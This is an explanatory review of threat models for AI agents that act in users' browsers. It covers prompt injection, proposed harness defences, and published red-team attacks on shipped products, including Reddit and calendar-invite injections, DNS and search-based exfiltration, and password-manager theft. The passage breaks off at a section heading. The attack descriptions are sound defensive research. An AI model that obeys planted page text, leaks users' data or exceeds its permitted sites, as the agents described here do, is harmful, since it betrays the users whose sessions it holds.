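# Threat models for AI agents that act inside a user's web browser

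## How an AI agent works inside a browser, and which browser protections it bypasses

A browser agent is an AI system that reads web pages and acts in a browser on a user's behalf. The user describes a task in ordinary language, such as comparing hotel prices or filling in a registration form, and the agent clicks, types and moves between sites to complete it. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Perplexity offer browser agents. Many useful tasks require the agent to work inside accounts where the user is already logged in, which creates a security problem. A misdirected agent can leak private data, open sites that its task does not cover or exceed its permissions, and a hostile browser extension can remove its safeguards.

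A browser agent has two parts, a planner and a harness. The planner is a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind ChatGPT, and it proposes each next action. The harness is ordinary program code that shows the planner pages, checks its proposals and carries them out. Iqbal (2026) argues in *What It Is, Not What It Says* that oversight of the agent has to sit outside the model, in code, because nothing written on a page can persuade code.

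### One cycle of a task

Suppose a user asks an agent to complete a shipping form. The harness first captures the page in a format the planner can read. It could send the page's code, a tree of HTML elements, but this is unwieldy on real pages. *Building Browser Agents* (Vardanyan, 2025), which draws on a year of running a commercial agent, gives the example of a single text box, labelled "Total Weight (kg)", that took more than 100 lines of HTML. A screenshot preserves the layout a person would see, but models often miss small targets such as the 24-pixel day cells in a calendar. The third option is an accessibility snapshot, which the harness takes from the tree of roles and labels that browsers already maintain for screen readers. Vardanyan's text box takes only a few lines in the snapshot, where it has the reference number 39. Sites with poor accessibility labelling leave gaps in the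 snapshot, so some agents combine it with screenshots.

The planner reads the captured page together with the user's request and proposes an action in a fixed format, such as typing specified text into element 39. The harness finds that element on the live page and types the text. If the planner works from a screenshot, it supplies screen coordinates instead of an element number. *The Hidden Dangers of Browsing AI Agents* (Mudryi, Chaklosh and Wójcik, 2025) lists the usual actions as going to an address, extracting content, entering text and submitting a form. The page changes, the harness captures it again, and the cycle repeats until the task is done.

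When the harness submits the form, the browser attaches the user's cookies, the small pieces of stored data that a site uses to recognise a logged-in user. *Claude in Chrome*, a threat analysis by the security company Zenity Labs, points out that the website cannot distinguish the agent's actions from the user's.

The agent also keeps a history of the user's instructions, its observations and its responses, as *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes. Data from one page stays available to the planner after the agent moves to another. This data often leaves the user's machine. According to Jacobs, in *Google introduces agentic AI browsing to Chrome with "Auto Browse"*, Chrome streams the agent's page interactions to Google's servers, where the Gemini models process them. Varonis' *Deep Dive into Architectural Vulnerabilities in Agentic LLM Browsers*,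 a study of four AI browsers, shows traffic in the other direction, with Perplexity's servers sending the local browser raw commands that specified even click coordinates and waiting times.

### Three constructions and what each can reach

Some companies build the agent into the browser itself. Google's auto browse, for example, works in dedicated Chrome tabs with simulated keyboard and mouse input, and it can sign in to sites through Chrome's password manager if the user agrees. Google launched it in the United States in January 2026 for its two most expensive AI subscriptions (MacRumors, *Google Chrome Gets Gemini Side Panel and Agentic Browsing Features*, 2026). In December, it extended the feature to the cheaper AI Plus tier in the United States and India (McNeal, *Chrome’s auto browse feature is coming to the cheaper AI Plus tier*, 2026). Microsoft's Copilot in Edge and Brave's Leo are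 also built into their browsers, but in the Varonis study, last updated in April 2026, both answered questions and summarised pages without carrying out multi-step tasks on their own.

OpenAI has withdrawn ChatGPT Atlas, a native agent that appears in much of the research on this subject. It launched the browser in October 2025 and set August 9, 2026 as the day it would stop working. OpenAI's *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* directs users to the ChatGPT desktop app and a Chrome extension, and its *ChatGPT Atlas retirement* confirms that Atlas no longer receives updates. Findings about Atlas still matter as evidence about this type of design, since OpenAI moved the agent to other products.

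An agent can also be an extension added to the user's existing browser. Anthropic offers Claude in Chrome this way on all its paid plans. OpenAI's extension gained control of open tabs on October 15, 2026. Its Work mode can send messages, fill in forms and download files, while its Chat mode only reads (Rijo, 2026, *ChatGPT gains control of Chrome tabs to fill forms and send messages*). *Mind the Web* (Shapira, Gandhi and colleagues, 2025) ranks extension-based agents as the most closely integrated type it examined, with direct access to page content, tabs, active sessions and, given the right permissions, local files.

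The line between native agents and extensions is blurry in practice. Comet, Perplexity's browser, looks native to users, but Varonis found that it runs on three internal extensions. Perplexity force-installs these extensions, and users cannot remove them through the normal settings page.

In the third construction, an outside program drives a browser through an automation interface, such as the Chrome DevTools Protocol, which Chrome provides for debugging tools. The open-source agent Browser Use works this way. Such a program typically opens a fresh browser with none of the user's cookies or saved passwords, although the user may log in during the task. If the program runs on the user's own computer, it can still reach the files there. Some companies run the browser on a remote server, which also prevents the agent from reaching the user's files. OpenAI's earlier Operator did this, but it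 could keep the user logged in between sessions.

OpenAI now lets users choose between a separate browser and their existing Chrome profile. The browser inside the ChatGPT desktop app keeps its own state, and OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app* recommends the Chrome extension when a task needs the user's existing profile and signed-in sessions. The separate browser is safer because it holds less worth stealing, but this also makes it less useful for many tasks.

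### What an extension may do

A browser extension is a program that runs outside the sandbox that confines web pages. It usually has a background service worker, along with content scripts that run inside the pages the user visits and can read and change them. An extension requests permissions in its manifest, a file that comes with it. Host permissions specify which sites the extension can access, and other permissions allow it to use particular browser functions. Google's *Declare permissions* describes the system as a way to limit the damage if malware compromises an extension.

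Permissions limit an extension to what its job requires, but this limit is loose for a general-purpose agent, whose job requires access to nearly everything. Anthropic's *Get started with Claude in Chrome* lists fifteen permissions that the extension requires. Several are mundane, like the one for notifications. Others are broader. The "tabs" permission lets the extension open, close and switch between tabs, "downloads" lets it save and open files, and "debugger" lets it click, type and take screenshots. In Google's *Permissions list*, "debugger" carries the warning "Read and change all your data on all websites". Zenity Labs found that Claude in Chrome could also list the network requests a tab had made and run JavaScript in the open page.

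### How browsers keep sites apart

Browsers separate pages mainly by origin, which is the combination of scheme, host and port in a web address. Two pages served over http from www.example.com share an origin. Changing http to https, dropping the "www" or using port 8080 would each produce a different origin.

The same-origin policy stops a script from one origin reading data that belongs to another. Roesner and Kohlbrenner, in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, give the example of a malicious site open in one tab and a bank in another. The malicious site can read neither the bank's page nor its cookies. Even if it embeds the bank in a frame (a page displayed within a page), the two cannot read each other without explicit permission. The policy governs only automated flows, so a person can still copy an account number from one site and paste it into another. Site isolation reinforces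 the boundary by running different sites in separate operating-system processes, so that breaking into one process does not expose the contents of another.

Cross-site scripting is the classic way around the policy. The attacker plants a script in a page of the victim site, perhaps through a comment box, and the browser runs it with that site's authority. Sites defend against this by sanitising what users submit, removing or disabling any markup that could execute.

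In cross-site request forgery, a hostile page causes the visitor's browser to send a request to another site, such as an order to transfer money. The browser attaches the visitor's cookies, so the site accepts the order as genuine. The hostile page doesn't need to read anything from the other site. Sites defend themselves by requiring a secret token that only their own pages contain, and browsers withhold cookies from many requests that other sites trigger.

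### Indirect prompt injection

Indirect prompt injection, the most important attack on browser agents, uses no script. An attacker plants instructions in content that the agent will read, and the planner may follow them as if the user had given them. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025), written for Chrome's security team, calls this the primary new threat to all such agents. The planted text can be on a malicious site, in third-party content inside a frame, or in a user review on a legitimate shop's site. An attacker who can place text on a site does not need to control it.

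A planner cannot reliably ignore such text because an LLM processes instructions and data as one sequence of tokens, the fragments of text it reads (Google, 2026). With a database, a programmer can fix the command in advance and pass the user's data separately, so that the database never executes the data. An LLM has no separate input for data. Developers can lower the odds of a successful attack by training the model to favour the user's words over the page's and by marking page content as untrusted. However, Google's guidance concludes that nobody can guarantee safety inside the model itself, because models are probabilistic. Parker, from the team that ships Chrome, describes the browser's own planner as "inherently vulnerable" for as long as it reads untrusted pages.

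Web pages also contain many instructions that the agent should follow, a difficulty that better training would not obviously remove. For example, the agent may need to enter a date in a specified format or confirm an address before paying. Shapira and colleagues exploited this by phrasing their injections as helpful guidance for the task, without overtly telling the agent to disregard the user. A planner that refused all instructions from pages would be safe from this attack but could hardly complete a form.

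### Why the protections miss the agent

Browser protections restrict what code can do, but an agent under prompt injection runs no foreign code. Sanitising is the first protection to fail, because plain text contains no executable markup and so passes a filter that would catch a script. Iqbal notes that the text can then lead the agent to do, with the user's authority, what the filter prevents scripts from doing.

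The same-origin policy does not stop an agent from moving data between sites, because it compares the origin of a script with the origin of the data the script requests, while the agent belongs to no site and has the user's permission to read many of them. The agent can read a payment page and later type into a form on an unrelated site, carrying the data across in its interaction history. Wang and colleagues describe the injected text as acting like a "script" for the agent. They also show that the boundary between origins can fail without an attacker. If a user asks the agent to summarize a page that contains a frame from another origin and to write the summary into a box on that page, the agent may copy the framed content into the outer site.

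Site isolation still keeps different sites in separate processes, but the harness collects content from them and sends it to one planner. Parker accepts that an unrestricted agent, once compromised, effectively bypasses site isolation. Forbidding agents to work across sites would prevent this, but it would also defeat their purpose. Parker gives the example of an agent that collects ingredients from a recipe site and fills a shopping cart on another site.

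Defences against request forgery also fail when the agent opens the real page and presses the real button, because the request then includes both the secret token and the cookies. Links can also be used in an attack that resembles the older form of request forgery. A link to an AI service can contain a prompt in its address, so one click might make the agent follow an attacker's instructions. Varonis found that Comet's code disables the agent's tools whenever a prompt arrives through such a link, and this protection worked when Varonis tested it.

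Browsers also rely on a person being present. They wait for a click before allowing a pop-up, ask before sharing the camera, and display the site's address so the user can check it. An agent can make the click itself, and the user may not be watching the screen.

The harness cannot reliably use the browser's records to separate a site's own content from third-party content. When a third party's script writes into the main page, the browser attributes the result to the site that owns the page. Across 1,270 real pages, Iqbal found that this standard attribution assigned 58.7% of third-party elements to the wrong party. Iqbal also cites measurements that found third parties on 92% of pages, with a median of 66 on the thousand most popular sites.

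The same-origin policy and related rules still stop hostile scripts after an agent follows a malicious page's instructions, but they do little to protect data that passes through the agent. Brave's *Agentic Browser Security* concluded that the rules are then "effectively useless", which is fair for that data but too strong in general. Roesner and Kohlbrenner argue more precisely that where an agent can read across origins, the policy is only as strong as the agent's resistance to prompt injection.

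A browser agent is open to what computer security calls the confused deputy problem, in which a program holds authority from one party and takes direction from another. In 1988 Norm Hardy gave the example of a compiler that had permission to write to its system's billing file. A user without that permission named the billing file as the place for the compiler's output, and the compiler overwrote it. *ceLLMate* (2025), a proposal for confining browser agents, refers to the "ambient authority" of logged-in sessions, meaning that the agent can use the user's powers at every step, whichever page prompted the step. The agent's planner can take direction from any sentence it reads, including one that a stranger left in a product review, whereas Hardy's compiler was misdirected by a file name that a user typed.

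## The threat model: an untrusted planner and four harms to contain

A threat model describes what a system has to protect, who might attack it and which of its parts the defender relies on. In *Threat Modeling Agentic AI Web Browsers*, a talk for the standards body W3C, Onofri (2025) starts by asking what we are working on and what can go wrong. In May 2025, Mudryi and colleagues published what they called the first end-to-end threat model for browsing agents. Several research groups have since written narrower ones alongside proposed defences. They differ on whether to trust the language model at all, but they agree that the harness has to protect the user even when the planner proposes the wrong action. They base that conclusion on the design, so it doesn't depend on how often attacks succeed.

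### What an attacker could take or change

*The Verifiable Action Card* (Irshad, Mughees and colleagues, 2026) aims to protect the user's authority, meaning logged-in sessions and stored credentials, and the integrity of irreversible actions, such as sending a message, paying, posting or deleting. Keeping passwords secret is not enough, because an attacker who steers the agent can use a logged-in session without learning the password.

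Private page data also needs protection. *SPIDES* (Zverev, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a defence that tracks what has influenced each action, counts names, addresses, emails and chat messages as private.

The policy is also an asset to protect. If an attacker can edit the rules on what the agent may do, the harness still checks every action, but against the attacker's rules. *AGATE* (2026), a threat model for LLM agents in general, therefore includes the access controls around the policy among the parts that must be trustworthy.

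### Where attackers get in

Zverev and colleagues' threat model includes hostile content that reaches the agent from a website the attacker runs, a post on a trusted site or a third-party frame. If a site lets users post working HTML, they treat that as a separate vulnerability, such as cross-site scripting.

The user may never see the hostile text. Irshad and colleagues point to screen-reader labels, placeholder text in empty form fields, and hidden page elements. Agents often read pages through the screen-reader labels, so an attacker who controls one can misrepresent a button to the planner while the user sees nothing unusual.

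Third-party scripts are harder to classify than frames, because an advertising or analytics script that a site loads into its main page shares the site's origin. *WebMCP-Phalanx* (2026) examines the consequences for WebMCP, a standard through which web pages offer tools directly to agents: the site's own program and its advertisers' scripts can reach the same list of tools. Iqbal adds that the script's owner may be honest, and the attacker may supply only a promotional note that the script carries.

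Iqbal also restricts the threat model to attacks that require the agent. This excludes scripts that can already read a page's private data without using the planner.

Other browser extensions are a separate threat because they can attack the user without influencing the planner. *Passwords and FIDO2 Are Meant To Be Secret* (2025) assumes an attacker who has tricked the user into installing a malicious extension or has compromised one already installed. This attacker can see web requests and the data in them before the browser sends them. The paper cites a 2020 discovery of 500 Chrome extensions that secretly uploaded browsing data. *Towards Browser Controls to Protect Cookies from Malicious Extensions* (2024) assumes a stronger attacker, whose extension has any permission it asks for, runs on every page and tries to steal or alter the user's cookies.

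### Why the planner is not trusted

Defences for a browser agent usually rely on the user's own instruction, the operating system, the browser and the harness. How far the harness can be trusted depends partly on where it runs. W3C's threat model for the web treats the browser's parent process, which runs outside the sandbox for page content, as a primary trust anchor. A check made there is more reliable than the same check made inside a sandboxed page process, which a hostile page has a better chance of compromising.

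The planner should be treated as untrusted, and prompt injection is only one of the reasons. Model training lowers the success rate of injected instructions, but Zverev and colleagues note that its effect varies between models and that attackers who adapt to a defence can get past it. The planner may also make mistakes when no attacker is present, as Iqbal's threat model allows. Onofri points out that a language model may respond differently to the same input, so a task that succeeded in testing may still fail in use.

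In *Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents*, Kim, Choi and Lee (2025) describe a case between attack and error, which they call data injection. A user asks an agent to find a program's installation guide and follow it. The agent finds a fake guide and runs the attacker's commands. The guide contains no instruction to disregard the user, and the planner has done what the user asked, so training a model to obey only its user would not help here.

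A planner could also have misaligned goals, meaning that training left it with aims that differ from the user's. It might then propose a harmful action without any hostile page or mistake. Research on browser agents has concentrated on injection, and some threat models leave out other causes. Kim and colleagues exclude hallucination, while *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (2026) excludes model errors unrelated to injection. The harness, however, receives the same proposal, such as a command to change a password, whether it came from an injected instruction, a slip or a misaligned goal, so a check that does not depend on knowing the cause can cover all three.

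Kim and colleagues cite a rule from browser engineering that supports this reasoning. Under the "Rule of 2", a component should combine no more than two of untrusted data, an unsafe implementation and high privilege. A planner in a logged-in browser has all three. Since the first two are hard to remove, the planner's privilege should be limited to proposing actions, and the harness should hold the authority to carry them out.

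For every output *x* and every browser state *s*, the harness may carry out *x* in *s* only if the policy permits *x* in *s*. A detector that works most of the time does not meet this requirement. If it misses one attack in a hundred, an attacker who tries 100 independent variants gets at least one through with probability 1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 63%. A deterministic control returns the same result however often the attacker tries, although a bug or a loose rule can still make that result wrong.

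If the planner is untrusted, nothing it writes counts as evidence that an action is safe. *AGATE* does not accept the model's own claim that an action is safe or approved. Irshad and colleagues apply this to approval requests. If the planner writes the summary that the user reads before clicking "approve", an attacker who controls the planner also controls what the user thinks they are approving. Vardanyan recommends that code check the target element's properties before each action and apply rules the model cannot override.

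These checks apply to actions, so an untrusted planner can still stall, abandon the task or give the user a false answer.

### The worst-case adversary

Zverev and colleagues assume that the adversary chooses a model's response whenever the model's input contains untrusted content or material derived from it. This assumption covers both the planner's proposed actions and the answers of a second model, which has no tools and which SPIDES uses to read hostile text. The defender still controls the harness, which checks every action. Zverev and colleagues call this adversary Byzantine, a term from distributed computing for a component that may fail in any way, including by sending false messages. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* makes essentially the same assumption.

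Zverev and colleagues nevertheless list the language model and its provider as trusted. The two positions are compatible because the adversary takes over only when untrusted content enters. Until then, Zverev and colleagues treat the model as working for the user. *Secure-CUA* (2026), a defence for agents that operate computers, similarly trusts the model's parameters but does not assume that the model will decide correctly when it reads untrusted input.

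This timing leaves the other causes of bad behaviour uncovered. If the planner has seen nothing untrusted, SPIDES lets it send private data to any site, on the grounds that no attacker has influenced the decision. That reasoning holds for injection, but the rule does not protect the user from a planner that makes a mistake or has misaligned goals from the start. A stricter threat model would let the adversary choose every planner output from the first step. A site list fixed before the task begins could meet that standard, but a rule that checks only whether untrusted content influenced an action could not.

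Testing every possible planner output is impossible, so Zverev and colleagues substitute a fixed sequence of browser actions in 50 of their 56 attack scenarios. In these 50, the hostile content is an instruction. Once it reaches the planner, the test program replaces the planner's chosen action with a sequence designed to achieve the attacker's goal. The other six scenarios use misleading data. The researchers kept the models' real responses in those six because they could not tell from a response which decision had depended on the planted data, or predict every question the agent would ask the second model. Those scenarios therefore test how particular models behave, which is a weaker test than assuming the worst case. The 50 substitutions also try only one sequence per scenario, so any claim about other outputs depends on the analysis of the rules.

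Zverev and colleagues adopt this assumption to separate the benefit of their control from the model's own resistance, which changes with each new model. The assumption could be considered too pessimistic, since current models resist many injections. Attack success rates measured this way are useful for comparing controls, but they do not estimate how often a real attacker would succeed. Designing for the worst case can also mean blocking actions that a well-behaved planner would have carried out correctly, or asking the user about them.

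### What four defences trust and leave out

A security claim holds only under its threat model, and threat models differ widely. The Verifiable Action Card rebuilds each approval request from the pending action itself. *ceLLMate* checks the agent's web requests against a policy. *Prismata* (Villa, Tan and colleagues, 2026) hides or disables the parts of a page the task does not need.

| Defence | What it trusts | How it treats the model | What it excludes |
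|---|---|---|---|
| SPIDES, by Zverev and colleagues | User, browser, harness and tools, model provider, operators of sites on the user's trusted list | Trusted until untrusted content enters, then under the adversary's control | Browser exploits, cross-site scripting, cross-site request forgery |
| Verifiable Action Card, by Irshad and colleagues | User's typed instruction, agent's code, the code that executes actions, browser interface, operating system | Potentially compromised throughout | Compromise of the operating system, deception that changes the user's own instruction |
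| *ceLLMate* | Browser, user's prompt, site descriptions and policies from developers or other approved authors | Enforcement works with any agent; a separate model selects policies from trusted input | Malicious extensions, tracking of data flows, agents that can change browser settings or read local files |
| Prismata, by Villa and colleagues | Benign sites with standard defences against hostile scripts, the code that filters pages and actions | The models that label page content may be open to attack | Cross-site scripting, image-based attacks, attacks within the task's own permissions |

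SPIDES and *ceLLMate* both depend on website developers. In SPIDES, site operators label which parts of a page are trustworthy and who may read them. If the user adds a dishonest site to the trusted list, its operator can label hostile text as trusted. Villa and colleagues avoid this dependence by having models infer the labels from the page's structure. They accept that a small share of those inferences may be exposed to the attacker's text.

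*ceLLMate* also uses a language model, to choose a policy that fits the user's request. The model makes this choice from the request and the available policies, so text on a web page cannot influence it. The model could still choose badly, so the user has to confirm the choice.

None of the four includes a hostile extension among its attackers. *ceLLMate* explicitly excludes malicious extensions, saying that a user who has one installed has bigger problems than prompt injection. That may be true, but the prototype is itself a Chrome extension, and another extension that interferes with web requests could undermine it. The paper notes that building the control into the browser would make the exclusion unnecessary. *WebMCP-Phalanx* also excludes extensions, because they run under a different privilege model from page scripts.

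*ceLLMate* assumes that the agent stays within web pages, which also needs to be checked for each product. Claude in Chrome, for example, requires the "debugger" permission. An agent with that permission fits the assumption only if its harness prevents the planner from using the more powerful functions.

### How ordinary steps combine into a leak

Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities*, a study by a security company, follows the data instead of listing trusted parts. It divides an agentic browser into four trust zones:

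- The chat context holds the conversation history and the agent's local state.
- Third-party servers run the language model when an outside company provides it.
- Browsing origins are the websites the user interacts with, each a separate zone with its own private data.
- The external network is the rest of the internet, including sites and documents that an attacker controls.

Trail of Bits then names four ways data can cross between these zones without adequate control. INJECTION brings outside content into the chat context, for instance when the agent opens a web page or a PDF. CTX_IN ("context in") brings in private data from a site or from the browsing history. REV_CTX_IN does the reverse, using data from the chat context to change something in a browsing origin, for example by logging the user in. CTX_OUT uses data from the chat context in a request to the external network.

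Agents do all of these things in ordinary work, and the danger grows when an attacker combines them. INJECTION alone can plant a false statement in the conversation. Adding CTX_OUT lets the attacker extract what the conversation already contains, and adding CTX_IN lets the attacker steal data from sites where the user is logged in. A hostile page directs the agent to such a site, the agent reads private data there, and the planner puts that data in a web address the attacker controls. When the agent opens the address, the attacker's server receives the data as part of the request, without the agent uploading a file or submitting a form.

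Blocking any one of the three steps would prevent this theft. But blocking INJECTION would stop the agent from reading the web, blocking CTX_IN would stop it from working in the user's accounts, and blocking CTX_OUT would stop it from opening pages. A useful defence therefore has to restrict how the steps combine, for example by limiting outside requests once private data has entered the context.

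Trail of Bits counts data sent to a third-party model as having left the user's control, while Zverev and colleagues trust the model provider in SPIDES. Under the Trail of Bits view, an agent that reads the user's inbox with a third-party model has already disclosed it to another company, even if no attacker sees a message.

A leak can also happen within a single site. In one of Zverev and colleagues' test scenarios, an attacker uses a direct message on a social network to tell the agent to copy the user's private recovery email address into the user's public profile there. In Trail of Bits' terms, the data follows CTX_IN and then REV_CTX_IN, with no request to the external network. So whether a transfer counts as theft depends on who can read the result.

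### The four harms in the shop example

In the shop example, an invented case, a user asks an agent to order headphones from an online shop where the user has an account. The agent runs as a browser extension, which also stores the agent's policy. The policy lets the agent read and act only on the shop's site, and place one order of up to $100 for delivery to the saved address. One product review contains hostile instructions. The planner follows them and tries four things in turn.

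It first tries to post the saved address in a public reply to the review. This is data exfiltration, in which private data reaches an unauthorised party. Zverev and colleagues define it using the set *D* of parties allowed to read the data and the set *P* of parties who can read it at its destination. The transfer is a leak unless *P* is a subset of *D*. Here *D* contains the user and the shop, while *P* contains everyone.

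A site list would not help, because the address never leaves the shop's site. The harness could hide the address from the planner, which only has to press the button for delivery to the saved address. Otherwise, it could compare the two sets of readers before the agent submits the reply, or refuse to submit it because the policy does not mention posting reviews. Once the reply is public, the browser can no longer contain the leak.

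The planner next tries to open the user's mail. This is unauthorised domain access, which means reading or acting on a site that the task or policy does not cover. Reading alone can cause harm, because the messages enter the planner's context and may be sent to the model provider. The safest place to stop the visit is just before the browser sends the request. Checking only the planner's command to open an address is not enough. *ceLLMate* describes restricting that command in the open-source agent Browser Use, which still reached the page by searching on DuckDuckGo and clicking the result. Vardanyan recommends limiting network access to the sites the task requires, which covers every route to the page.

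The third attempt, to change the shop account's password, is privilege escalation beyond policy, in which the agent performs an action, on any site, that its policy does not allow. Kim and colleagues use "privilege escalation" more broadly, to include unauthorised access to private data. The narrower meaning is useful because this attempt happens on a permitted site and need not reveal anything, so neither a list of permitted sites nor a comparison of readers would catch it.

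To stop the password change, the harness must determine what a click will do. Zverev and colleagues observe that the same click command can follow a link or delete an account, depending on the page. The harness can examine the button before the agent clicks it, inspect the resulting web request before the browser sends it, or ask the user. It must also check the details of permitted actions. Irshad and colleagues give the example of a contact form with a hidden field that adds the attacker as a recipient. The user asked the agent to submit the form, but not to send the message to the attacker. In the shop example, the policy permits an order, but not one for $400 or for delivery to a stranger.

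Finally, the planner tries to add the mail site to the agent's list of permitted sites. That list is in the extension, so changing it is extension tampering. This harm covers altering, impersonating or commanding the extension that carries the agent or its safeguards, as well as adding a hostile extension. If the attempt succeeded, the planner could return to the user's mail and the harness would allow it. The harness should therefore give the planner no action that can change the policy and should keep the agent out of the extension's settings. Only the user or an administrator should be able to loosen the list, through an interface that web pages and the planner cannot operate.

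A hostile extension could attempt the same change without the planner's help and without any review. Browsers give each extension its own origin. According to *Passwords and FIDO2 Are Meant To Be Secret*, this prevents one extension from directly reading another's data or scripts. The protection doesn't cover data in a web page, so if the agent types the user's address into the shop's form, a malicious extension with access to the page can read it. Defenses against this attacker belong in the extension's installation, the permissions it receives, and the browser's own code.

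A subtler review might persuade the agent to buy worse headphones for $95. This would cause none of the four harms, because the agent would stay on the permitted site and within its spending limit. Villa and colleagues exclude such attacks from Prismata when the task requires reading reviews, and they describe fake reviews as a moderation problem that predates web agents. The policy limits what the user can lose, but choosing good headphones still depends on the planner's judgement.

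## Demonstrated attacks on shipped agents: stolen data, visits outside the task and actions beyond permission

Researchers have produced the first three harms in the shop example on products that anyone could install. They typically plant text where the agent will read it, make an ordinary request from a test account and record the result. One success proves that an attacker's text can cause the harm despite the product's safeguards. It doesn't show how often the attack works, because the researchers choose the wording, the request and which recording to publish. It also doesn't show that anyone has attacked real users.

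Zenity Labs' *PerplexedBrowser*, an account of an attack on Perplexity's browser Comet, openly describes this selection. The researchers sent calendar invitations from one of their Google accounts to another and revised the planted text until it worked with many different requests. They published no success rate, but one would have meant little after so much tuning. A criminal could test an attack in the same way and then send the victim a single invitation, although the researchers point out that so many trial runs are easy to notice and offer a chance to catch the attacker.

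Several of the researchers also have a commercial interest in the results. Zenity's *PleaseFix Vulnerabilities*, an overview of its attacks on five browser agents, ends with an invitation to book a sales demonstration. LayerX sells a product for protecting agentic browsers, and Brave was building a rival agent when it tested Comet. These interests may affect which products the companies test and how alarming they make the findings sound. But vendors have confirmed some of the findings. Perplexity, for example, reproduced the calendar attack and classed it as critical.

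### Data exfiltration

In August 2025, Brave published an attack on Comet that began with instructions in a Reddit comment. They were behind a spoiler tag, which hides text until it is clicked. The user opened the thread and clicked Comet's button to summarise the page. Comet then copied the user's email address from their Perplexity account page, had Perplexity send a login code to that address, and read the code in Gmail, where the user was already logged in. It posted the email address and the code as a reply to the comment, so the attacker could take over the user's Perplexity account.

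Comet posted the stolen data to Reddit, the site the user had asked it to read, so a rule against contacting unfamiliar sites would not have blocked that step. Keeping the agent out of Gmail during a summarising task would have protected the code. So would a harness that did not let the agent post comments, which summarising a page does not require.

Trail of Bits tested several agentic browsers and found ways to extract data from them. In the simplest leak, the agent put information from the chat into a web address on the attacker's server and opened it. Where safeguards limited the agent to approved sites, Trail of Bits sent the data out through those sites. Trail of Bits doesn't name the products because their makers declined to coordinate publication, so outsiders cannot check the results on those products.

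One method sent stolen data through domain name system (DNS) lookups, which a browser uses to find a site's numerical address before opening it. The agent put the data in front of an approved domain, forming the name of a subdomain that didn't exist. No page loaded, but the browser had already sent the data in the lookup. The attacker has to be able to see these lookups in transit, and encrypting them would hide the data, so the method suits someone on the user's network better than a remote attacker.

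In a second method, the agent searched Google for the stolen data together with words so rare that hardly anyone else would enter them. The attacker then looked for those words in Google Search Console, which shows site owners the searches that brought up their pages. The attacker did not need access to the user's network.

A list of approved sites fails here because the agent contacts only approved names, and the planner writes the secret into the name or the search box. A harness could block the planner from composing addresses and searches once it has read private data. That would close both channels but also stop the agent from looking up a product mentioned in an email. Trail of Bits proposes a compromise in which the sites an agent has already read determine which ones it may contact.

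Two other tests by Trail of Bits show how little an attacker needs to start with. In the first, the researchers sent an Instagram user a direct message containing instructions for the agent. When the user asked for a summary of the page or of the latest message, the agent collected contact names or snippets of other messages. It could send them to an outside address or, if it had a tool for using the page, through the Instagram chat. In the second, the agent searched for nearby restaurants, inferred the user's town from the results and put the town's name in a web address.

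In June 2026, LayerX described an attack called BioShocking that succeeded on all six products it lists: Atlas, Comet, Claude in Chrome, and the smaller browsers Fellou, Genspark and Sigma. The user asks the agent to solve a puzzle on a malicious page. The puzzle rewards wrong answers, and LayerX argues that this leads the agent to stop treating its safety rules as binding. For the last step, the agent opens another address on the puzzle's site, which redirects to a code repository on GitHub that belongs to the user's employer. The agent copies login credentials from the repository and hands them over as part of the game. None of the six agents flagged the theft as a violation of its rules, according to *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* (Mascellino, 2026).

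LayerX put the credentials in a plain text file for the test, and it doesn't report how many attempts each product took. Six successes show that the weakness is widespread but reveal little about how reliably an attacker could exploit it. LayerX's explanation is also unproven, because LayerX reports no comparison with a page that gave the same final instruction without a game. The puzzle may have contributed less than the name suggests.

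A harness that checked only the address the planner requested would miss the redirect, because that address belongs to the puzzle's own site. The harness has to check where the browser ends up before the planner reads the page.

### Unauthorised domain access

Most thefts from a logged-in account require the agent to visit a site unrelated to the user's task. In a Trail of Bits demonstration, the agent was asked to summarise a page, and planted text sent it to a different service where the user was logged in. The browser automatically attached the user's cookies, and the agent read the user's name in the service's greeting and leaked it through a domain name lookup.

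Trail of Bits compares this to cross-site request forgery, but the attacker gains more from an agent because it can read the site's reply and pass it on.

A visit can also harm the user without revealing anything at the time. Trail of Bits placed a login link for an attacker's account on a malicious page. When the user asked for a summary, the agent opened the link and silently logged the user in to that account. If the user then entered private information, thinking the account was their own, the attacker could read it. Some browsers also add the agent's visits to the user's history, so an attacker could fill that history with illegal sites.

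Forced visits are more dangerous when the browser lacks recent security fixes. Trail of Bits found that many agentic browsers run versions of Chromium, the open-source code behind Chrome, that are weeks or months behind on these fixes. An attacker could use an injected instruction to send the agent to a page that exploits an unfixed flaw and takes over the whole browser. The published demonstrations do not combine an injected instruction with such an exploit.

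Claude in Chrome made an unapproved visit with no attacker involved. In its "Ask before acting" mode, the extension shows the user a plan that includes the expected sites. When Zenity Labs asked it to summarise a page, the agent also visited Wikipedia, which was not in the plan. The visit was harmless, but the plan the user had approved was only a prediction of the model's behaviour, and no code enforced it.

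The calendar attack on Comet reached beyond websites to files on the user's computer. The user asked Comet to accept a meeting. Text far down in the invitation sent the agent to the researchers' site, which directed it to the user's disk, which browsers can display through addresses beginning with file://. Comet searched the folders, opened a file of dummy credentials, put the contents in a web address and sent them out by opening that address. In one version of the attack, Zenity Labs saw Comet display a warning after it had sent the data. In another, Comet worked in the background and displayed no warning.

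A site list protects local files only if it applies to every kind of address the browser can open.

Programs running on the user's computer are exposed in a similar way. Developers often run tools that only their own machine can reach, at an address called localhost, and many of these tools accept commands from whoever connects. Zenity reports that Comet opened such addresses freely, while safeguards in Gemini in Chrome and Copilot in Edge failed to block them. Comet gave the attacker full control of the machine through a local tool for running AI models. Gemini did the same through a Jupyter notebook, a program for running code in a web page, and Edge's agent corrupted a database. These attacks work only on machines that run such tools, so they mainly endanger developers.

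Password managers are a more common target. Perplexity offers an integration with 1Password, whose browser extension could stay unlocked for up to eight hours by default and log the user in to the 1Password website automatically. Zenity Labs' second *PerplexedBrowser* post describes using a calendar invitation to send Comet to that website. The agent searched for a saved login, revealed the password and leaked it in a web address. The attack worked without breaking 1Password's encryption because the user had already unlocked the vault and the agent was using the user's session.

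### Privilege escalation beyond policy

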